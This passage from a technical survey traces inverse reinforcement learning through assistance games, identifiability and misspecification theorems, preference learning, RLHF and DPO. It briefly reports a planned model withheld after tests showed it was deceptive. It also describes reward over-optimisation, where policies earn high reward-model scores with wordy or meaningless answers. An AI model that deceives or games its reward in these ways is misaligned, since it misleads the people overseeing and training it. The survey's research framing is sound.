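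θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) stands for the trajectory's feature totals, φ_θ for the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to be understood. This demonstrator visited several good areas. Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot performed better and estimated the reward more accurately after the instructive demonstrations.

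The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was using, which a real person would not know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pair of policies requires someone to program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality".

The game is also hard to solve. Games in which two players each have private information are, in general, far beyond practical computation. In CIRL only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a problem for one agent with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In their larger problems, the simulated person again chose to teach.

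### Is it a goal or a mistake?

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether anyone could infer a person's goals even with perfect information. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it far from solved.

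A machine with this table could already copy the person perfectly. To do better, it needs an error model, which identifies the mistakes in the person's behaviour. Christiano called this model "the main affair". If someone plays a losing chess move, for example, a helper should assume that the player wanted to win.

More data does not provide a model of human error, because a more accurate prediction of behaviour includes the mistakes without identifying them as mistakes. Christiano accepted that simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

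Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this doubt into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair with

p(R) = π

For any reward there is a planner that satisfies this equation, namely one that produces π whatever the reward is. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward at all. The two-state agent, which goes to B and stays there, has at least these explanations:

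| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the policy with the highest total reward | 1 in B, 0 in A | Take the agent to B |
| Anti-rational: picks the policy with the lowest total reward | −1 in B, 0 in A | Keep the agent in A |
| Indifferent: produces the same policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for switching in A or staying in B, 0 for other actions | Leave the agent's actions as they are |

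The anti-rational explanation works for any person. Define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This ambiguity goes beyond the one Ng and Russell described, because they assumed an optimal agent. Without any assumption about the planner, a wrong guess about the reward can lead to a very large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others to show that for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

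When several theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

The indifferent and greedy explanations are close to the simplest possible. A short piece of code can turn any pair that explains π into π by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few lines of code can also turn π into either of these explanations, so neither is much more complex than π.

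Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complicated. It has to include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds during an experiment. This is a conjecture supported by examples, and all the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. But the argument about minus signs does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we cannot choose between a goal and its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

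They conclude that a learner cannot infer values from behaviour alone. It also needs "normative assumptions" about rationality or about what people value, which observation cannot supply. This is less damaging to IRL than it may sound, since every method since Kalman's has made such an assumption. People also judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they presumably share some assumptions.

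### Varying the task, learning the biases and staying uncertain

Some of the ordinary ambiguity about an agent's reward goes away if the observer can change the task. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who watches an optimal agent under enough different transition probabilities can determine its reward up to scale and an added constant.

The third state, C, which the agent never visited, shows how this works. Suppose the observer now offers a choice between staying in A for good and a gamble that leads permanently to B or C. If the agent accepts the gamble as long as the chance of C is below one in four, and if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, then

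0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × C = 0, so C = −3

Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh went further in 2017 with repeated IRL, in which a person's lasting preferences, such as a concern for safety, add to the known reward of each new task. Suppose being in state B is worth d more to the person than being in state A, where d lies between −1 and 1. If an observer adds a known bonus c for being in A, the person's choice shows whether d is larger or smaller than c. By always setting c in the middle of the remaining range, the observer can narrow the range's width from 2 to about 0.002 in ten tasks.

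In another version, the machine acts for the person in a series of tasks it does not choose. The person gives a demonstration only when the machine does noticeably worse than the person would have. The number of such mistakes is limited, however many tasks follow. This is closer to how someone might train an assistant, although it still requires the person to be rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still holds when the transition probabilities vary, because an anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves exactly like a rational agent with reward R in every environment. The bonuses can help distinguish the two only if the observer assumes that the agent wants them, in which case an anti-rational agent should avoid them. That assumption is normative, though it is often reasonable when the bonus is money.

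Another reply is to learn the biases as well as the reward. Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019 by training a neural network to represent the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version "a promising first try". According to them, the network either started close to noisy rationality and adapted to the behaviour, or learned from examples in which the reward was known. Both approaches therefore add the kind of assumption that the theorem requires. Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Shah and colleagues found significant practical difficulties.

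Other researchers have specified particular kinds of mistake by hand. In one model that MIT CSAIL reported on, the agent plans only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Such an agent might use its only key to get closer to a gem and then find that reaching the gem takes two keys. An observer who expects this kind of mistake can still tell which gem the agent wanted. The model inferred the right goal 75 per cent of the time. Russell called the work a step towards modelling how people actually turn goals into behaviour.

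A machine could also remain uncertain about the reward, as in CIRL. A robot that isn't sure what the person wants has a reason to watch or ask, so uncertainty helps when the robot can learn more. But the robot still needs assumptions about the planner. When a CIRL robot has to act without further information, its best policy is to plan for the average reward, by the same argument that Ramachandran and Amir used. If it considers R and −R equally likely, the average is zero and it has no reason to prefer any action. Watching the person for longer will not help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

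### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Nobody has a complete model of human behaviour, so in practice it matters how much error an approximate one causes. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford worked this out for the three usual assumptions: that the demonstrator is optimal, follows the Boltzmann model, or follows the maximum causal entropy model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which contains earlier work from this project, noted that there had been little research on the question, more than twenty years after Ng and Russell's first algorithms.

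They began with the case in which the model is right. They let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the current state and action. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ then produce the same Boltzmann policy if and only if there is a potential Φ such that, for every state and action,

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

where both averages are over the next state. The same condition applies to maximum causal entropy. In both cases the observer must know how noisy the demonstrator is. The potential is the one from reward shaping, so it does not affect the ranking of policies. The averages allow another change, in which some outcomes of an action become more rewarding and others less, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

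Neither change matters while the environment stays the same. If the model of behaviour is right and there is enough data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann or maximum entropy behaviour recovers the correct ranking of all policies. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can recover the best policies if the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the best actions when several are equally good. In nearly every environment, however, this learner cannot rank the other policies.

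But the guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes even slightly. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They proved that if the transition probabilities differ at all between training and use, any behaviour can be explained by two rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions do not affect the next state.

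A small calculation shows why. Suppose "switch" fails one time in ten in the two-state example. Now add a reward of 900 for each failed switch and −100 for each successful one. The average is

0.10 × 900 − 0.90 × 100 = 0

so the addition has no effect on behaviour, and the observer cannot tell whether it is there. If the failure rate rises to 11 per cent, the average becomes

0.11 × 900 − 0.89 × 100 = 10

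This is far more than the reward of 1 for being in B, so the agent would switch back and forth forever. With the signs reversed, the addition would penalise switching by 10. Because the hidden rewards could be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change in the environment could matter.

A person with such rewards would be very strange, and a designer can exclude them, as Fu and colleagues did by making the reward depend only on the state. The learner can then transfer what it has learned to a new environment if the designer is right about the form of the reward, but the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environment does not show whether this is so.

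Skalse and Abate then studied what happens when the learner's model of behaviour is wrong. Suppose the learner assumes that a reward R leads to the policy f(R), but the person actually follows g(R). The learner observes g(R_true), where R_true is the person's true reward, and infers some R with f(R) = g(R_true). The model f is robust to this error if every such R is equivalent to R_true, meaning that both rewards have the same best policies or, under a stricter definition, give the same ranking of all policies.

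| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is usually unknown anyway |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong value for how noisy the person is |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong value for how noisy the person is |

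If the aim is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works even when people make mistakes of any kind and at any rate, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every state. It fails when habits or biases make a worse action more common than the best one. If someone who would rather be in B goes to A six times out of ten out of habit, the learner infers that A is better, and more data only strengthens that wrong inference.

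Even the two noisy models make different predictions. Suppose route 3 in the three-route example is now better than routes 1 and 2 by 0.3. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the driver still takes the road to routes 1 and 2 about 60 per cent of the time, because that road offers two routes. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model would wrongly conclude that this road leads to the best route.

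Errors about the environment are worse. None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, and none is reliably robust to small disturbances of the observed policy. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner uses 0.91, and the learned reward contains a potential of 1,000 in B and 0 in A. Under the person's discount factor the potential has no effect. Under the learner's, it leaves behind an extra reward of

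(0.90 − 0.91) × 1,000 = −10

for every step that ends in B, and the best policy is now to avoid B.

These are again worst cases, and a learner that prefers small rewards would not choose such a potential without a reason. Skalse and Abate say that most of their analysis carries over to more general definitions, which can include a learner's preferences among rewards. They also cite 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan and others, in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Improving the model of the person is therefore worthwhile, but a nearly correct model may still give a badly wrong reward.

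### An assistant that does not know what it is building

For nearly a decade, researchers could solve only toy assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, created an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. They build a house from a plan that only the person can see. When either of them places or removes a block, both gain a point if the change brings the structure closer to the plan and lose a point if it takes the structure further away.

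A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. An assistant that does not know the plan usually places the wrong block, so in early training it learned mainly that building is a bad idea, and it ended up building almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program for games such as chess and Go that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. From the history of the game so far, the network predicts:

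- which block the plan has at each position;
- what the person will do next;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which actions of the assistant are worth considering.

The search uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and scores each one by its average reward across the plans that are possible according to the network. The assistant can therefore start with work that nearly any house requires, such as digging the foundations, and leave the decorations until the plan is clearer.

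Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulated person in training, so they had to decide how that person should behave. They compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. The table shows four of the models. A lower prediction error means the model predicted people's actions better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO), roughly a Boltzmann model | 12.23 | 99% |
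| AlphaZero, close to rational | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The rational models built much faster than people, predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The cloned model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors compounded and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which plans towards the goal but gives extra weight to actions people tend to take. This supports Christiano's view that the model of human error is the main problem.

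With that model as the simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or remove from 245 to 179, and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate an experienced human helper reduced the number only to 241.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three assistants, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

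This experiment is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant. But it avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the researchers told everyone what to build. They could learn what human mistakes look like by comparing each person's actions with a known goal. No one can specify a person's values in advance to make the same comparison.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the task was done. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, and less reason to make bad work look good, since pleasing the user would not be enough. They did not test this, nor did they compare AssistanceZero with the full method companies were using to train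 chatbots from people's comparisons of answers, because that method does not fit easily into a two-player game.

### Russell and the critics in 2026

In October 2026 Russell commented on OpenAI's decision not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he thinks it is impossible to build machines that know exactly what people want. He first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regrets it, partly because it suggests a single procedure after which people can leave the system to itself.

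This is consistent with his long-standing objection to fixed objectives, but more cautious than the hope expressed in the 2016 paper for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". Theorems published since then justify that caution. A machine can converge to the right purpose only if its assumptions about people are close enough to the truth, and some kinds of error prevent convergence however small they are. In November 2026 Russell was still asking who stays in control as AI agents gain autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

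Vincent Conitzer's lecture slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, raise a difficulty that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. A very advanced AI might want to ask people about its decisions, but they might not understand the options well enough to give a useful answer. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it prefers dinner or a trip to the park, but that does not help the family choose a country. The Minecraft players could correct their assistant because they had the plan in front of them and could see that the walls were too high.

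## Asking people to compare, 2011 to 2026

The Minecraft players only had to notice when their assistant went wrong. For some tasks, people can recognize mistakes but can't demonstrate what to do, and in 2011 and 2012 several groups of researchers designed learning algorithms for such cases.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had the robot, instead of the expert, give the demonstrations. The robot tries out a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. From the rankings, the robot estimates how good other policies would be and uses the estimate to build the next candidate. The researchers tested the method on one robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. A year later, in *APRIL*, they gave robot swarms as a case where neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor IRL is usable, because an expert can hardly write a reward function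 for a swarm or demonstrate what it should do. The expert can often still rank the swarm's attempts.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli let the learner choose which pairs of short runs to submit for comparison. The two runs in each pair began in the same state.

Comparisons also let a learner surpass a demonstrator's level of performance, which is the level imitation aims for. The learner can keep improving as long as the person judging can tell better from worse.

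### From answers to a reward

The usual model of such answers comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two outcomes have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers outcome 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Boltzmann model with only two options. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from random shocks to each reward, as in Rust's model of Harold Zurcher.

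Suppose a researcher describes the two routes to the airport to many drivers, and 80 per cent of them say route 1 is better. The difference in reward is then about 1.39, the same as under maximum entropy IRL when 80 per cent of trips used route 1.

To fit a reward function to many answers, the learner minimises

loss = −Σ log σ( r(preferred outcome) − r(rejected outcome) )

With ten answers, eight of them for route 1, the loss is 6.93 if the two rewards are equal. It falls to 5.00 at a difference of 1.39 and rises to 6.49 at a difference of 3, because the model then gives too little probability to the choices of the two drivers who disagreed. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the loss, so the answers can't fully determine the rewards.

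The two methods agree on the routes because the demonstrator and the judge had the same two options. Usually their options differ. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a judge chooses between the two trajectories on the screen, whereas a demonstrator implicitly chooses among all possible trajectories.

This makes a demonstration more informative than a comparison. If a faultless driver picks one route out of 1,000, the researcher learns that it is at least as good as each of the other 999, while a comparison gives only one such inequality. But the researcher has to know what the 1,000 routes were. Suppose a third route to the airport is closed for repairs, but the researcher thinks it is open. Nobody takes it, so IRL will infer that drivers dislike it. Jeon and colleagues call an unseen set of options risky for this reason. A comparison avoids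 this problem and also makes the arithmetic easier, since the denominator has two terms instead of one for every trajectory.

### Backflips and Atari games

Two years after asking whether anyone could infer a person's goals from behaviour, Paul Christiano tried asking people directly what they preferred. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people could not perform but could recognise when done well, such as controlling a many-jointed robot with a very non-human body. Akrour's group had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and hand-coded features, and Wilson's group had used simulated answers. The new tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, or gave the agent only the pixels of a video game.

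Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy under the current estimate of the reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, calls it a tie or skips the pair.
3. Supervised learning fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the answers so far. The reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

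The researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. They also trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
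| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, and sometimes as good as the true reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-cheetah moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused it |

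People typically took three to five seconds to answer, so the robot tasks and Atari games needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

On some tasks the learned reward worked better than the true one. In Enduro an agent scores by overtaking, which it seldom does by chance. The judges favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score. The judges were in effect shaping the reward, as designers had done by hand in the 1990s. But in Q*bert the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

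The evidence is limited because each result with human answers on the standard tasks comes from a single training run, and the researchers themselves answered the questions for two of the robot tasks and all the new behaviours. But nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, and a novice could not have demonstrated one with the robot's controls.

One experiment exposed a problem that returned with language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so it was unreliable in situations that a better agent reached. They concluded that people have to keep answering questions while the agent learns.

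### Better than the best demonstration

Comparisons can also make bad demonstrations useful. Suppose a learner driver completes three laps at average speeds of 10, 20 and 30 kilometres an hour, and an observer ranks the faster laps higher. A method that matches feature expectations would aim for the average, 20. A reward fitted to the ranking rises with speed, so a system that maximises it will try speeds above 30, such as 40. The ranking contains no information about whether the car can safely take the corners at that speed.

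In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, cuts them into shorter pieces, and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward network to give higher totals to pieces from better demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the learned reward. No judge has to be present during training, and the algorithm does not need a record of the demonstrator's actions. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any single demonstration.

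For the main Atari test, partly trained agents played 12 games of each title, and the researchers ranked these demonstrations by their true scores. They hid the score display from the reward network. The table compares T-REX with a form of behavioural cloning that is not given the actions, and with Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
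|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored zero in the other, Hero, though each score is the best of three training runs. Its most spectacular result, in Q*bert, is the least convincing, because the learned reward predicted the scores of good games poorly. The agent did well there by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. For Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, however, the learned reward tracked the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations.

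Unlike rankings computed from true scores, rankings made by people contain errors. Paid workers who ranked videos of the same games agreed with the true order in 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX, trained on their rankings, still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight. Syed and Schapire's method had needed a designer to specify which features are good, whereas T-REX got that information from the rankings.

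### Is preference learning a kind of IRL?

Jeon and colleagues argue that demonstrations, comparisons and many other things people do are all evidence about one reward function. In each case the person picks an option according to the Boltzmann model, and only the set of options differs. The value of an option is the reward of the robot behaviour it stands for.

| What the person does | What the person chooses from |
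|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory |
| Compares two trajectories | The two on the screen |
| Pushes a robot's arm to correct it | Every possible push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing |

The robot has to translate a push or a button press into a trajectory. It interprets a push as a preference for a version of the original motion that bends smoothly through the new position. It interprets being switched off as a preference for stopping there over whatever it was about to do.

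A learner can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. After ten recorded decisions, the observer of the two-state agent was 93 per cent sure that B is worth 1 more than A. If the agent also said that it preferred visiting B to visiting A, the observer would multiply the weight of that reward by σ(1) = 0.73 and the weight of the reward under which A and B are equal by 0.5, which would raise its confidence to 95 per cent. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best evidence to ask for at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments.

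Whether this work counts as IRL depends on how broadly one uses the term. In the narrow sense, IRL means learning a reward from demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues write that reward learning from demonstrations is "often called" inverse reinforcement learning, and they list comparisons separately. Christiano and colleagues also describe IRL as an alternative to their method, one that fails when nobody can demonstrate the task, though they call their own method an instance of cooperative IRL.

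In the wide usage, IRL covers any method that infers a reward from what people choose. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the IRL problem as one of preference elicitation. Brown and colleagues call T-REX an IRL algorithm, although it learns from a ranking of demonstrations and would learn nothing from a single one.

The mathematics supports the wide usage, because the likelihood is the same apart from the set of options. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection therefore applies to comparisons as well, since a judge with reward −R who always picks the worse outcome gives the same answers as an honest judge with reward R. But the narrow usage marks a real difference in the work, because someone who fits a reward to comparisons does not have to calculate what else the person could have done. The reward models that companies use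 to train chatbots are a product of IRL under the wide usage, but only closely related to it under the narrow one.

### From robots to chatbots

A language model trained on web pages learns to continue text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. OpenAI researchers had already used comparisons to improve summaries when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied them to requests of every kind. They started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. The procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

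1. About 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. There were about 13,000 prompts. This is behavioural cloning.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors rank between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learns from them with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. The PPO algorithm trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model of step 1.

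In step 3, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the episode ends. Because the score covers the whole answer, the long chains of consequences that made IRL difficult have mostly gone.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

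Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained it with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70 per cent, so it was about as accurate as another contractor would be. Ouyang and colleagues say the method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. The contractors also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts had wanted.

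This process still uses demonstrations, but the reward comes from comparisons. According to Zeng and colleagues, good example answers usually cost more to collect than comparisons, and models that only imitate the examples perform worse than models that also go through the other two steps. They say this is partly because a reward model can lead the language model to better answers than any in the examples.

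### Doing without the reward model

Step 3 is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip it, using a formula that will look familiar. For a prompt x and an answer y, step 3 looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model from step 1, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

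π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. If β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, this is the maximum entropy formula with answers in place of trajectories. With any other reference model, it has the form that Dvijotham and Todorov found for an agent that pays to depart from its passive dynamics. The derivation does not mention maximum entropy IRL, but two of the paper's authors, Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon, had helped to develop guided cost learning and adversarial imitation.

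Maximum entropy IRL uses this formula to get from behaviour to a reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to write the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since there are far too many possible answers. In 2016 Finn's robot had to make repeated trials to estimate the corresponding sum. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, the loss becomes

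−Σ log σ( β log[ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

The policy is the only unknown left, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons by supervised learning, without using a separate reward model or generating new answers.

In the example of the two routes, a smaller β moves the policy further from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy takes each route half the time, and 80 per cent of judges prefer route 1. With β = 1, the policy that fits best takes route 1 in 80 per cent of trips, a ratio of 4 to 1. With β = 0.5, the ratio rises to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of trips. With β = 2, it falls to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

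Some ambiguity in the reward remains, but it is harmless here. If two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they produce the same comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that they also lead to the same best policy.

They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's about 57 per cent. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of the time against the original summaries and PPO 26 per cent. The dialogue test was weaker because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the untrained one and had to use a substitute.

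DPO is awkward for anyone who values IRL for its reusable rewards. Its reward, the logarithm of π over π_ref, is inseparable from the policy, much like the classifier's score that Fu and colleagues had to split in two. This matters less in a chatbot than in a robot, because adding a word to a text always has the same effect, while the effect of a robot's action can change with its body or surroundings.

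### When the score stops meaning anything

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor thing to maximise. Suppose that, when two answers are equally good, 60 per cent of judges prefer the one that is 100 words longer. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward difference of ln 1.5, about 0.41. A reward model that extends the trend in a straight line will give 4.1 extra points for 1,000 unnecessary words, and predict that 98 per cent of judges would prefer the longer answer.

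Real systems fail in similar ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike. It describes the problem as making decisions with a misspecified model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how too much training can also produce nonsense. Only a tiny fraction of all strings of words mean anything, but the reward model gives every string a score, and some meaningless ones score highly.

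The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences. As they optimised a policy against an imperfect reward model, the policy's performance under the stronger model could eventually fall. Fresh comparisons, as in Pong, slow this decline, and so does the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but neither makes the reward model correct.

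Partly for this reason, human comparisons are no longer almost the only source of reward. According to *RubricHub* (2026), early work on aligning language models relied mainly on human comparisons, and other rewards appeared later. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides current reinforcement learning for language models into three kinds by the source of the reward.

| Source of the reward | Suited to | Drawback |
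|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Almost any task | Need many judgements, and the resulting score is hard to interpret |
| Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests | Mathematics and code | Need an answer that a computer can check |
| Rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model marks | Explanations, safety, work that deserves partial credit | Depend on how well the other model marks |

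Comparisons add little when a computer can check the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls such checks cheaper and less subjective than rubrics. They also don't rely on a model trained to predict what people like. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), developers' recent technical reports point to the use of rubrics and programmed checks in large-scale training.

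Comparisons are still widely used for tasks that have no automatic check. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for such tasks, and calls RLHF and DPO standard tools. It also cites a study in which rubrics worked better than preference-trained reward models for teaching models to follow instructions. Comparisons and rubrics can be combined, since comparisons contain evidence about which criteria matter. *C2* (2026) uses only choices between pairs of answers to train one model to write rubrics and another to decide whether each rubric is worth following.

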